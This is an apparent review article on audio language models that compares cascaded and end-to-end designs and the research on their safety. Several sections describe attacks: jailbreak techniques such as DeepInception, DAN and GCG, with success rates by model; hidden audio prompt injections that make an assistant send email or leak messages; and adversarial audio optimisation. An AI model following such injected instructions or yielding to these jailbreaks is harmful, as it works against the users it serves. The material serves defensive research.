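# Safety, security and evaluation of audio language models after the move from cascaded to end-to-end designs

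## How cascaded and end-to-end voice systems work

An audio language model uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer speech or other sound. People use these systems to talk to an assistant on their phones, ask questions about a recording, and deal with businesses that use software to answer the phone. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people use voice and dictation features in ChatGPT each week.

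Developers build audio language models in two main ways. In a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the speech, and a text language model receives only the transcript. In an end-to-end model, the language model receives a numerical representation of the sound itself, with no transcript in between. Both designs usually contain a backbone, a language model trained on text before it was connected to audio. *Cascaded to End-to-End* (He, Qi and colleagues, Princeton University, 2024) argued that the move from cascades to end-to-end models creates new safety and security risks and leaves existing tests out of date. Judging that argument requires knowing what reaches the backbone in each design.

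### A spoken request in a cascade

Suppose a woman takes about ten seconds to say to her phone, "Can you move my dentist's appointment to Thursday afternoon, and let my sister know I'll be late picking up the children?" She hesitates before "Thursday" and sounds worried, and a child is crying in the next room.

The microphone delivers a waveform, a long list of air-pressure measurements. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and that many later systems reuse, works with 16,000 measurements a second, so the ten-second request becomes 160,000 numbers. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps that follow. Whisper cuts the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and computes how much energy each window holds in each of 80 frequency bands. The result is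 a spectrogram, a picture of the sound, which is 1,000 columns wide for this request. The spectrogram then passes through two small filtering layers, the second of which moves two columns at a time and so leaves 500 frames of 20 milliseconds each. An encoder, a stack of neural-network layers in which every frame can draw on every other, converts the frames into 500 vectors (lists of numbers). Finally, a decoder uses these vectors and the text so far to produce the transcript one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

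Whisper's decoder is itself a small language model, so it can make the mistakes language models make. Early versions often inserted a plausible but wrong name for the speaker, because many transcripts in the training data included speakers' names. Radford and colleagues fixed this by training the model further on transcripts without them.

The woman's request is 21 words long, or roughly 25 to 30 tokens. The backbone receives only those tokens, the developer's standing instructions and any earlier conversation. It produces a written answer, which a speech synthesiser turns into sound. The chain also needs a component that detects when the speaker has finished, and a hesitation such as the one before "Thursday" can trigger it too early.

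Transcription has removed her worry, her accent, the pause and the crying child. According to He and colleagues, it discards information such as intonation, pronunciation, the presence of several speakers and the background scene. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* that a cascade removes all paralinguistic information, meaning whatever a voice conveys beyond the words, such as tone, emphasis, accent, emotion and identity. This is slightly overstated, because a recogniser like Whisper writes question marks, which keep a trace of intonation, and a speaker's choice of words can reveal a region or an age. Some developers also add a component that labels who is speaking. But anything that passes through a cascade does so as text, which a person or an automatic filter can read.

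### The same request in an end-to-end model

Qwen2-Audio, which Alibaba released in 2024 with openly available parameters, processes the request in almost the same way at first. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same sampling rate and windows, but with 128 frequency bands instead of 80, and an audio encoder initialised with the parameters of a later Whisper model. A cascade and an end-to-end model can therefore share every stage up to the point where Whisper's decoder would start generating text, and diverge from there.

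Qwen2-Audio has no such decoder. A pooling layer merges neighbouring frames in pairs, so each resulting vector represents about 40 milliseconds of sound and the ten-second request becomes about 250 vectors. These go straight into the backbone, a text model called Qwen-7B. Language models first convert each text token into a vector, called its embedding. The audio vectors enter at the same point, alongside the embeddings of any text the user has typed.

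An adapter, a small network between the encoder and the backbone, converts the audio vectors into a form the backbone can process. *Voxtral* (2025) describes two open models from the French company Mistral AI. In the smaller model, the encoder has 640 million parameters, the adapter 25 million and the backbone 3.6 billion. Voxtral's adapter also shortens the sequence by a factor of four, from 50 vectors a second to 12.5, or 125 for the request. When Mistral's team tried 6.25 vectors a second, the error rate in French transcription rose by more than 1%. At 12.5, the model answered spoken questions slightly better than at 50. The team guesses that at 12.5 vectors a second, one audio vector holds about as much information as one text embedding.

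These counts cover only the speech, but Whisper-style encoders process audio in 30-second blocks and pad shorter recordings with silence. For one padded block, *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) reports 750 vectors in Qwen2-Audio and 300 in LLaMA-Omni2, whose adapter combines every five frames into one.

The kind of item matters more than the number of items. A text token is one choice from a fixed list, whereas an audio vector consists of thousands of numbers that vary continuously with the waveform, so two recordings with identical transcripts reach the backbone as different inputs. How much of that difference the backbone uses is an empirical question.

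### Continuous, discrete and hybrid representations

Some end-to-end models change such vectors before passing them on. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts current models by how they combine audio with text. Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral use continuous features, as described above.

GLM-4-Voice, a Chinese voice chatbot, represents speech as discrete tokens. Its tokeniser matches each stretch of sound to the closest entry in a codebook, a learned list of typical sound patterns, and passes on only that entry's number. The backbone's vocabulary includes these numbers, so the model handles speech much as it handles text. According to *GLM-4-Voice* (2024), the tokeniser produces 12.5 tokens a second from a single codebook, and its developers made it by modifying a speech recogniser. *Benchmarking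 Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) distinguishes semantic tokens, which are designed to capture linguistic content, from acoustic tokens, which are designed to let a decoder rebuild the original sound and so preserve the speaker's identity and the background noise. Because its tokeniser comes from a speech recogniser, GLM-4-Voice's tokens are mostly semantic, though they retain some acoustic information.

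If a text model has a vocabulary of 150,000 entries, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, and a 30-token transcript about 500. GLM-4-Voice's tokeniser produces 175 bits a second, or 1,750 bits for the ten-second request. The waveform itself, at the usual 16 bits per measurement, contains 2.56 million bits. A discrete end-to-end model can therefore carry more information about the voice than a cascade can, but far less than the original sound contained.

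Kimi-Audio, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a hybrid of the discrete and continuous approaches. The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that takes GLM-4-Voice's discrete tokens, computes continuous Whisper features for the same audio, reduces those features from 50 to 12.5 per second, and adds the two together before passing them to the backbone. Aloufi and colleagues, however, list Kimi-Audio as discrete in their table.

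| System | What reaches the backbone | Items for ten seconds of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade with Whisper | Text tokens | About 25 to 30 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous vectors | About 250 |
| Voxtral | Continuous vectors | 125 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | Continuous vectors | 100 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete audio tokens | 125 |
| Kimi-Audio | Discrete tokens with continuous features added | 125 |

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, describe a safety trade-off between discrete tokens and continuous features. Discrete tokens may discard acoustic cues that a model needs to recognise a dangerous situation, while continuous features keep those cues but give an attacker more to exploit. This is plausible, but the survey presents it as a general principle rather than a measured result, and Chen and colleagues designed their attack to work on all three kinds of model.

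### How developers train them

Training an end-to-end model usually starts from a finished text model and a finished audio encoder. In the first stage, pretraining, the system learns to connect the two. Chu and colleagues express the goal for Qwen2-Audio as maximising

$$P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \mathrm{Encoder}_\phi(a)),$$

the probability of the next text token $x_t$ given the text so far and the encoded audio $a$. Mistral's team gave Voxtral two exercises in equal measure: to write out what a stretch of audio contains, and to continue a passage in text after hearing the part before it. In the first pass over the data they held the encoder and the backbone fixed and trained only the adapter. Kimi-Audio's developers, who had about 13 million hours of audio, mixed text-only and audio-only material with exercises that convert one into the other.

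Developers then fine-tune the model on example conversations, which they often make cheaply by running existing text conversations through a speech synthesiser. Mistral's team found that a model trained only on synthetic speech coped poorly with real speakers, particularly those with accents, and often transcribed a question instead of answering it, so they added recordings of real people asking questions.

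The last stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. For Voxtral, a separate text model ranked the answers using a transcript instead of the audio. Mistral's team notes that such a judge can still assess meaning, style and factual coherence. But it cannot penalise an answer for missing the distress in a voice, or for exploiting it. Chu and colleagues name factuality and adherence to desired behaviour as the aims of this stage for Qwen2-Audio and describe no training on harmful spoken requests. Much of how such a model responds to spoken requests for something dangerous must therefore come from the text training of its backbone.

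### Why developers changed designs

Developers give three reasons for leaving cascades: delay, lost information and errors that pass from one stage to the next. The original ChatGPT voice mode chained three models and gave responses that OpenAI now describes as "slow and stilted". *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by two OpenAI engineers (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), adds that the chain did not account for tone or pacing.

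Delay has since become a weaker argument for end-to-end models. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) measured a delay of about 755 milliseconds before the first sound of an answer in a cascade with overlapping stages, and about 702 in an end-to-end model. In November 2026, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues played the same recordings of a haulier haggling over freight rates to two cascades and to GPT-Live, OpenAI's current voice model, making 77 calls to each system (*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, 2026). The median wait was 2.6 and 3.1 seconds for the cascades and 2.4 for GPT-Live, and the difference between GPT-Live and the faster cascade was within the margin of error.

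The designs differed more clearly in their errors. The cascades got 13.0% and 12.6% of spoken amounts of money wrong, while GPT-Live got 2.9% wrong. When the recorded haulier murmured "ok" while the agent was still talking, one cascade registered a deal in 3 of 15 calls, the other in 2, and GPT-Live in none. These counts are small, and all the recordings came from one speaker. Both cascades used the same speech recogniser, and GPT-Live ran on a different conversational model, so the study compares whole products and cannot isolate the effect of the design. It does show how a transcription error becomes an action once the system can sign agreements.

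*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cascade's intermediate outputs make errors easier to locate, whereas an end-to-end model makes fewer of its internal decisions visible. This advantage of cascades bears directly on safety.

### Which products use which design

ChatGPT has used both cascaded and end-to-end designs. Advanced Voice Mode, which followed the cascade, was a single model that took in and produced audio but waited for the user to stop speaking before it replied. GPT-Live, which became the default in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time. OpenAI still offers both older modes where available.

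GPT-Live is only partly end-to-end. The model that holds the conversation receives sound rather than a transcript, but it hands web searches and harder reasoning to another model. For outside developers, that second model can be "a backend text model like GPT‑6 Astra" or one from another company, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Uberti and Malkani explain that the system also derives written messages from the continuous audio, because the ChatGPT interface, OpenAI's analytics and parts of its safety infrastructure still depend on them.

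Cascades remain in ordinary use elsewhere. Pipecat and LiveKit, the frameworks behind the two cascades in the freight study, are open-source software for connecting a recogniser, a text model and a synthesiser that the developer chooses. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* recommends a cascade as the most practical option for a company that wants to run everything on its own machines. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, scores both cascaded and end-to-end systems.

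### Two kinds of attacker

Attacks on either design fall into two groups by who carries them out. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants a harmful answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. The user controls the entire input and doesn't need to conceal the attack from anyone. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material that the model processes for someone else. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a recorded meeting in which a participant planted a sound that makes the assistant send an email.

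Chen and colleagues call these direct and indirect prompt injection. They explain that the third party has a much harder task, because that attacker can alter only the recording, does not know what the user will ask, and has to keep the user from noticing. The harm also differs. An assistant may forward private messages without producing any sentence that breaks a content rule, so training a model to refuse dangerous questions does little to prevent this. Sound makes the problem worse because instructions and data can arrive through the same channel, as when the microphone picks up both the woman's request and a neighbour's television.

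### The claims of 2024

He and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The paper is a two-page argument with no experiments, so its claims are best read as predictions.

One risk of end-to-end models involves sensitive traits. Researchers have tried, "whether correctly or not", to infer a speaker's identity, age, gender, ethnicity, social class, emotions, personality, intoxication and mental health from their voice. An end-to-end model has access to the same cues and might act on them without being asked. The slides for He's talk *Cascaded to End-to-End* (2024) give an invented example in which two speakers ask for the same job advice, and the model suggests teaching to a young white woman and software engineering to a young Asian man. Someone could also deliberately use such a model for surveillance.

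According to He and colleagues, end-to-end models are more vulnerable to adversarial audio, which is sound that an attacker has altered by numerical optimisation so that the model responds as the attacker chooses. An attacker with access to the model's parameters can calculate how each small change in the waveform shifts the final answer, and adjust the sound step by step. Against a cascade, they argue, the attacker can at most cause a wrong transcript, which would have no more effect than hostile text. Their argument rests partly on earlier attacks on models that process images. The limit they describe for cascades is less reassuring than it sounds, because a wrong transcript can itself contain an instruction.

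He and colleagues also argued that some benchmarks reward behaviour that others in the field are trying to prevent. AIR-Bench and AudioBench, two widely used benchmarks for open models, give credit for recognising a speaker's gender, age or emotion, whereas OpenAI said that it designed GPT-4o, its first end-to-end voice model, to avoid inferring race or socioeconomic status. They also asked why anyone should deploy an end-to-end model where a cascade with a good speech recogniser would do, as it might for plain voice commands.

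## Do end-to-end models use more than the transcript?

The warnings from He and colleagues rest on the assumption that a model that receives sound will use it. But a model could turn speech into words somewhere in its layers, answer from the words and ignore the rest of the recording. It would then behave much like a cascade. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) tested how far this happens.

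### Acoustic surplus

*What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "I really love this place!" A man might say this warmly as he walks into a restaurant, or sourly after waiting an hour for a table, and the transcripts would be identical. The sound adds nothing to the words when the task is to decide whether he is talking about a place or a person, but it carries most of the information about whether he is being sarcastic.

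Billa calls this extra information the acoustic surplus of a task:

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

Here $A$ is the audio, $T$ is the transcript that a speech recogniser makes from it, and $Y$ is the correct answer. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The surplus is the information the audio gives about the answer, minus the information the transcript gives. It cannot be negative, because the recogniser uses only the audio to make the transcript.

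Yadavalli and colleagues estimated the surplus for sarcasm by training classifiers on 690 clips from television comedies, the same collection that Billa used. Half the clips are sarcastic, so the initial uncertainty is one bit. The audio removed 0.22 bits and the transcript about 0.02, a surplus of 0.20. For a classifier that is equally sure of every clip, 0.22 bits corresponds to about 77% correct answers and 0.02 bits to about 58%. These figures apply to single sentences. Earlier sentences would help the transcript more, since a speaker's previous words, such as a complaint about the wait, can show that the next sentence is sarcastic.

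Billa hypothesizes that where the surplus is close to zero, an end-to-end model and a cascade with the same backbone will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Billa's argument that this must hold for any model that recovers the transcript is too strong. When the surplus is zero, the sound cannot improve on the best possible use of the transcript, but it can still change an imperfect model's answer. Adversarial audio is the extreme case, since the alteration can change the answer even though it carries no information about the right one.

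### Comparing models that share a backbone

An end-to-end model may beat a cascade at commonsense questions because it contains a better language model. Billa therefore used matched-backbone comparisons, in which both systems contain the same language model and the remaining differences come from how they handle sound.

The study covered four end-to-end models: Qwen2-Audio, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Ultravox, an open model that connects Whisper's encoder to the text model Llama 3.1. It also covered five cascades, all of which used Whisper. Three used the same backbones as the open end-to-end models. The other two used Qwen2.5-7B, one with a large version of Whisper and one with a small version. Gemini had no matched cascade because its parameters are not public.

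The words are enough for four of the six tasks: answering trivia questions, sorting news stories into four topics, judging whether a review is positive, and answering multiple-choice commonsense questions. These four used synthetic voices. The other two, naming the emotion in lines from the comedy *Friends* and detecting sarcasm, used the actors' own voices.

Two systems can have equal accuracy while getting different questions right, so Billa compared their answers one by one with Cohen's kappa:

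$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two systems agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

On news topics, Ultravox and its matched cascade agreed at 0.93. The two cascades that differed only in the size of Whisper agreed at 0.93 to 0.98 on tasks that can be solved from the words alone, so Ultravox was about as close to its cascade as those two were to each other. When Ultravox and its cascade were both wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong topics at random. In 81% of these joint errors the transcript was correct, so the error came from Llama's reasoning. Other joint errors began when both systems misheard the same word. In one commonsense question, both turned "mountie"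 into "Amante", lost the clue to Canada and answered New York instead of Toronto.

Agreement was lower on the other tasks, at 0.78 for commonsense questions and 0.75 for reviews. Matching the cascade's backbone to the end-to-end model's raised agreement on commonsense questions from 0.65 to 0.78.

Qwen2-Audio was less like a cascade. Its kappa ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on the same three tasks, and matching the backbone hardly raised it. On reviews, matching lowered kappa from 0.62 to 0.54. Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio processes speech differently from a cascade. But the matched cascade contained Qwen2-7B, whereas Chu and colleagues, who built Qwen2-Audio, name its backbone as Qwen-7B. If they are right, the two systems were not properly matched, and some of the divergence may come from the backbone.

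### Emotion, sarcasm and noise

Direct access to the sound mostly did not help the open models where tone matters, although that is where it should help most. The table gives Billa's accuracy figures in percent, followed by each model's kappa with its matched cascade.

| System | News topics | Emotion | Sarcasm | Kappa, news | Kappa, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade (large Whisper, Qwen2.5-7B) | 85.0 | 51.8 | 60.0 | | |
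| Ultravox | 83.3 | 39.8 | 57.7 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 80.5 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 81.5 | 30.2 | 61.0 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.6 | 51.9 | 68.1 | no match | no match |

The three open end-to-end models scored 8 to 22 points below the cascade on emotion. Billa writes that they trailed on sarcasm too, but Phi-4-Multimodal was a point ahead, a difference too small to mean anything with 690 clips. Gemini was eight points ahead on sarcasm and level on emotion. Without a cascade that shares Gemini's backbone, nobody can tell whether Gemini used the actors' tone or just understood the lines better. The same problem affects all the accuracy columns, since this cascade's backbone differs from that of every end-to-end model in the table.

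Agreement fell on both tasks, as the hypothesis predicts when the surplus is large. But lower agreement does not show that a model uses tone well. On sarcasm, Qwen2-Audio had almost no agreement with its cascade (a kappa of 0.05), and its accuracy was close to chance.

Billa also added background chatter to the synthetic speech. When the chatter was as loud as the speaker, the strong cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points, while the end-to-end models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on reviews and commonsense questions. On reviews, Gemini led the cascade by 2.0 points without noise but trailed it by 5.6 with noise. Billa attributes the cascade's smaller losses to Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings. But Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio also contain Whisper's encoder, so probably either the cascade's advantage comes from Whisper's decoder or the end-to-end models lost that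 advantage in later training.

Even in quiet conditions, some end-to-end models understand speech much less well than text. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) defines the text–speech understanding gap as how much worse a speech-adapted model does on spoken questions than the original text model does on the same questions in writing. Averaged over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.2 points. Among end-to-end models, Qwen2.5-Omni lost 5.0, Qwen2-Audio 17.8 and GLM-4-Voice 20.1. A model with an accurate internal transcript should lose about as little as the cascade did. So even if current end-to-end models are "cascades in disguise", as Billa describes them, whatever Qwen2-Audio and GLM-4-Voice build internally is a poorer basis for answering than Whisper's output.

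### Looking for the transcript inside the model

A language model represents each position in its input as a vector, which each layer of the model updates in turn. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vectors from earlier layers, to see which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. *AudioLens* (2025) used it to study how audio language models recognise attributes of a sound, and Billa later used it to look for the spoken words.

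Almost no words were readable in the first half of the layers of either Ultravox or Qwen2-Audio, but they began to appear in later layers. At the last layer Billa examined, 34% of the tokens read out of Ultravox occurred in the true transcript, and some passages were recognisable paraphrases. For Qwen2-Audio, the share peaked at 23%, and the text was fragments in several languages.

Billa tested whether this text was good enough to answer from by giving the words read out of Ultravox to a separate copy of Llama. Llama's answers agreed with Ultravox's at a kappa of 0.94 on news topics, because a word like "football" identifies the topic, but at 0.14 on reviews and 0.25 on commonsense questions. Ultravox did well on the last two tasks, so it must have been using information that the logit lens missed. Most of the text also became readable only at the end of the network, where few layers remain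 that could use it.

Models can develop such a transcript without being trained to transcribe. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studied models trained only to predict the next item in sequences that switch between written words and discrete speech tokens. In the best model, the logit lens had the correct word among its top ten candidates at some layer for 62% of spoken words. The transcript formed while a word was still being spoken, so "kingdom" first appeared as "king". After "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens also showed "London", which nobody had said.

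Sternberg and colleagues also found that the effect depends on training. The figure was 4% for a comparable model trained without the mixed sequences, and 2% for one trained with them but without a backbone already trained on text. A model whose training was five-sixths mixed sequences reached only 3%. Internal transcription is therefore a common result of building on a text model, but developers can't assume that every end-to-end model does it.

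All these findings show what an observer can read from a model, which may differ from what the model uses. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction between observing internal states and intervening on them, and notes that speech research still relies heavily on observation.

Billa intervened on the models using LEACE, a technique that removes from a model's vectors the directions a linear classifier could use to predict a chosen property. Removing the directions that predict text reduced both models' scores to between 0.0% and 0.3% on every task. Removing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's score on news topics by four points. Billa concludes that the models need their internal text to perform the tasks.

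But random guessing would get 25% on news topics and 50% on reviews, so models that scored zero must have stopped giving valid answers. Billa applied the erasure at nine layers at once and kept it running while the models wrote their answers, so it may have destroyed their ability to produce words as well as their record of the words spoken. Erasing text only at the positions that hold audio would be a cleaner test. A narrower erasure, aimed at the sequence of spoken characters, lowered Ultravox's score from 86% to 64% on reviews and from 70% to 45% on commonsense questions. This still suggests that internal text matters, but not that the model depends on it entirely.

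Billa also erased the directions that predict pitch and loudness. Ultravox's score fell by only about three points on emotion and four on sarcasm, which Billa takes as a sign that the model has the acoustic information but does not use it. But the score fell by 13 points on news topics, where pitch should be irrelevant. Billa suspects this drop is an artefact of the synthetic voices. Pitch and loudness are also only a rough proxy for everything a voice conveys.

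### Words against tone of voice

Setting the words against the tone tests more directly what a model relies on. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 questions about emotion. In one part, actors speak neutral sentences, such as a remark about the time, in voices that express different emotions. Random guessing gives 12.5%. From the audio alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 34.9% of the emotions correctly and Qwen2.5-Omni 34.0%. When the researchers added a written transcript, Gemini rose to 41.7%, but Qwen2.5-Omni fell to 19.8%. The transcript only repeated what was already in the recording, so the written words made Qwen2.5-Omni rely less on the voice.

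Another part of LISTEN uses laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds. The five audio models scored between 15.7% and 22.7%, below the 32.6% they would have scored by always choosing the most common emotion. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models largely transcribe. That conclusion fits these results better than the results on neutral sentences, where the best models did almost three times as well as chance.

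Poor scores alone don't show where a model loses information. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) found that a simple classifier using Ultravox's final layer was 56% accurate at identifying which of six emotions a speaker was acting, while Ultravox itself was 17% accurate, no better than guessing. Billa then briefly trained the backbone on emotion questions, leaving the encoder and adapter unchanged. Ultravox's accuracy rose to 62%, so the information had already been reaching the backbone.

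Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, reached a similar result with four other models. They gave each model the transcript alone, then the transcript plus a written note of the tone, and measured how far real audio moved the model from the first result towards the second. In seven of eleven combinations of model and task, the tone was readable inside the model, but its answers only partly reflected it. DeSTA2.5-Audio called every clip a statement, even when rising pitch made it a question. Audio Flamingo 3, by contrast, covered 92% of the distance on one collection of acted emotions, but only 43% on another.

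Peng and Nuchged also changed the models' internal states. Shifting Qwen2.5-Omni's late-layer vectors in the direction typical of angry speech raised the share of angry clips it recognised from 37% to 100%. With a shift that large, models also began to mislabel clips from the opposite class. The experiment shows that the signal can change a model's answer, but not that the model would then use the signal correctly.

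Other evidence suggests that end-to-end models do use more than the transcript. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) gave a model either an audio clip or its own written caption of the clip, with the emotion left out, and compared its internal states. With the clip, the middle layers contained information about the speaker's role or mood that the caption lacked, and the model answered correctly more often. The study describes its account as qualitative, but its findings are hard to reconcile with the view that only the words count.

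### Newer models

Billa's models are old by the standards of late 2026, and developers have since tried to make models respond to more than the words. For example, *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that had tended to reason from an imagined transcript or caption, and a training method that rewards reasoning from acoustic properties instead. The resulting model performed about as well as Gemini 3 Pro across a range of audio benchmarks.

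Models have made uneven progress in using more than the transcript. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro was asked which of two replies better suited the emotion in a speaker's voice, and was right 48.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) found that adding audio to a transcript improved sarcasm detection by 1.0 to 6.8 points on average, with fewer missed cases but more false alarms.

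The cleanest comparison gives one model the same conversation as audio and as text, so that the whole network is the same in both conditions, not only the backbone. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) did this in ten languages. With transcripts in place of audio, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.4 points higher and Gemini 3.8 Flash 4.4 points higher, while Qwen3.8 Omni scored 1.4 points lower. In ordinary conversation, then, receiving audio was still a net disadvantage for the two Gemini models but no longer for Qwen3.8 Omni.

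### What an internal transcript means for safety

If Ultravox answers mostly from the words, a wording that gets past Llama's refusals in writing may also work when spoken. Llama's safeguards may carry over less reliably than these weaknesses. Cuervo and colleagues found that training on speech can make a model forget some of what its backbone could do. GLM-4-Voice, for example, scored 13.6 points lower than its original text model even on written questions. They measured knowledge and reasoning, not refusals, but ordinary speech training does nothing specific to protect refusals.

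An internal transcript is also much harder to check than a cascade's. The logit lens cannot replace a written record when only a third of the tokens it recovers match what the speaker said.

Ignoring tone does not protect a model from altered sound. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa divided the directions in which audio vectors vary into those in which text vectors also vary and those specific to audio. Five audio-specific directions accounted for 98% of the variation in the output of Qwen2-Audio's adapter, and removing them very slightly improved the model's predictions. Yet small changes in either kind of direction affected a backbone's predictions almost equally. An attacker who can alter the waveform may therefore be able to exploit variation that the model never learned to interpret. A cascade prevents this because its language model receives only the transcript.

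This last step is an inference, because Billa tested news stories, reviews and television dialogue, with no harmful requests and no attacker. Kappa measures agreement over typical recordings, whereas an attacker looks for unusual ones. With four equally common news topics, a kappa of 0.93 means the two systems disagree on about one story in twenty. Disagreement this rare matters little to someone choosing a product, but an attacker can try thousands of recordings and needs only one to work.

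## Text jailbreaks spoken aloud

The easiest way to attack an audio language model is to have a speech synthesiser read out a jailbreak that works in writing. The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters and no knowledge of acoustics, and can reuse many published text attacks. On a cascade, this should work about as well as typing, because the recogniser turns the speech back into text. On an end-to-end model, it works only if the spoken version affects the backbone in much the same way as the written one. Two studies tested this and came to opposite conclusions.

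### One cascade and three end-to-end models

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, tried five text attacks before designing their own, which alters the sound itself. They tested 50 harmful requests on four systems: the cascade FunAudioLLM and the end-to-end models Mini-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT. All four also accept typed input, so the team could give each system the same attack in writing and in speech. Their attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one of ten attempts produced an answer that a classifier labelled harmful.

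Four of the attacks keep their meaning when spoken. DeepInception wraps the request in layers of fiction, DAN gives the model a character to play, ICA puts examples of harmful questions and answers before the request, and the multilingual attack translates the request. The fifth, GCG, appends a gibberish-looking string that a computer search has found to make refusal less likely. The table shows the average results in percent.

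| Input | Cascade, typed | Cascade, spoken | End-to-end, typed | End-to-end, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10.0 | 24.0 | 14.7 | 12.7 |
| Four attacks that keep their meaning | 90.5 | 92.0 | 48.0 | 5.3 |
| GCG | 49.0 | 15.0 | 21.3 | 24.3 |

Across all five attacks, the average success rate against the end-to-end models was 42.7% in writing and 9.1% in speech. Without GCG, the drop is steeper, and most of the 5.3% average that remains in speech comes from DeepInception on Qwen2-Audio, which succeeded 58% of the time. The attacks almost always succeeded against the cascade. He et al. had argued that hostile audio can do no more to a cascade than hostile text, but hostile text was enough to jailbreak this one.

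The plain spoken requests worked better against the end-to-end models than the four attacks meant to improve on them. This suggests, as Chen, Song and colleagues also argue, that the models lost track of the request rather than recognising it and refusing. The spoken attacks averaged between 41 seconds for DeepInception and 136 seconds for the multilingual attack, but Whisper-style encoders accept only 30 seconds. SpeechGPT's tokeniser stops at 512 tokens, and even DeepInception, the shortest attack, needs about 1,175 audio tokens, ten times as many as in writing. In one case, Qwen2-Audio answered a question from the examples instead of the one the attacker wanted answered.

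GCG failed on the cascade for a different reason. About 7% of its strings consist of punctuation, which a synthesiser cannot pronounce. When the team transcribed the spoken strings with Whisper, the word error rate was 49%. The end-to-end models skip transcription, which may be why GCG did slightly better on them.

These results do not show that end-to-end designs are safer, because the four systems use different backbones. FunAudioLLM was already much easier to jailbreak with written prompts. The drop from written to spoken prompts is better evidence, since it compares each model with itself, but the experiment included only one cascade. It also left out Ultravox, the end-to-end model that Billa found closest to its matched cascade.

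### The alignment curse

In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied omni-models, which are end-to-end models trained jointly on several kinds of input, such as text, audio and images. This training pushes the model's internal states for a spoken sentence and its written version closer together, so that the model can apply what it learned from text to speech. If the states are similar enough, the model should respond similarly to a jailbreak whether it is written or spoken. "Alignment" in the title means the match between speech and text, not between a model and human values.

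The argument rests on a theorem. Let $P_{\text{text}}$ and $P_{\text{audio}}$ be the distributions of internal states that a set of jailbreaks produces when typed and when spoken. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and has no upper limit. The theorem states that if

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{audio}} \parallel P_{\text{text}}) \le \delta,$$

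then

$$\left|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{audio}}(\text{unsafe}) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{text}}(\text{unsafe})\right| \le \sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the model's probability of producing an unsafe answer from any given internal state is between 0 and 1. The average of this probability over the spoken inputs can therefore differ from the average over the typed inputs by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the spoken and typed distributions of internal states give to any set of states. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

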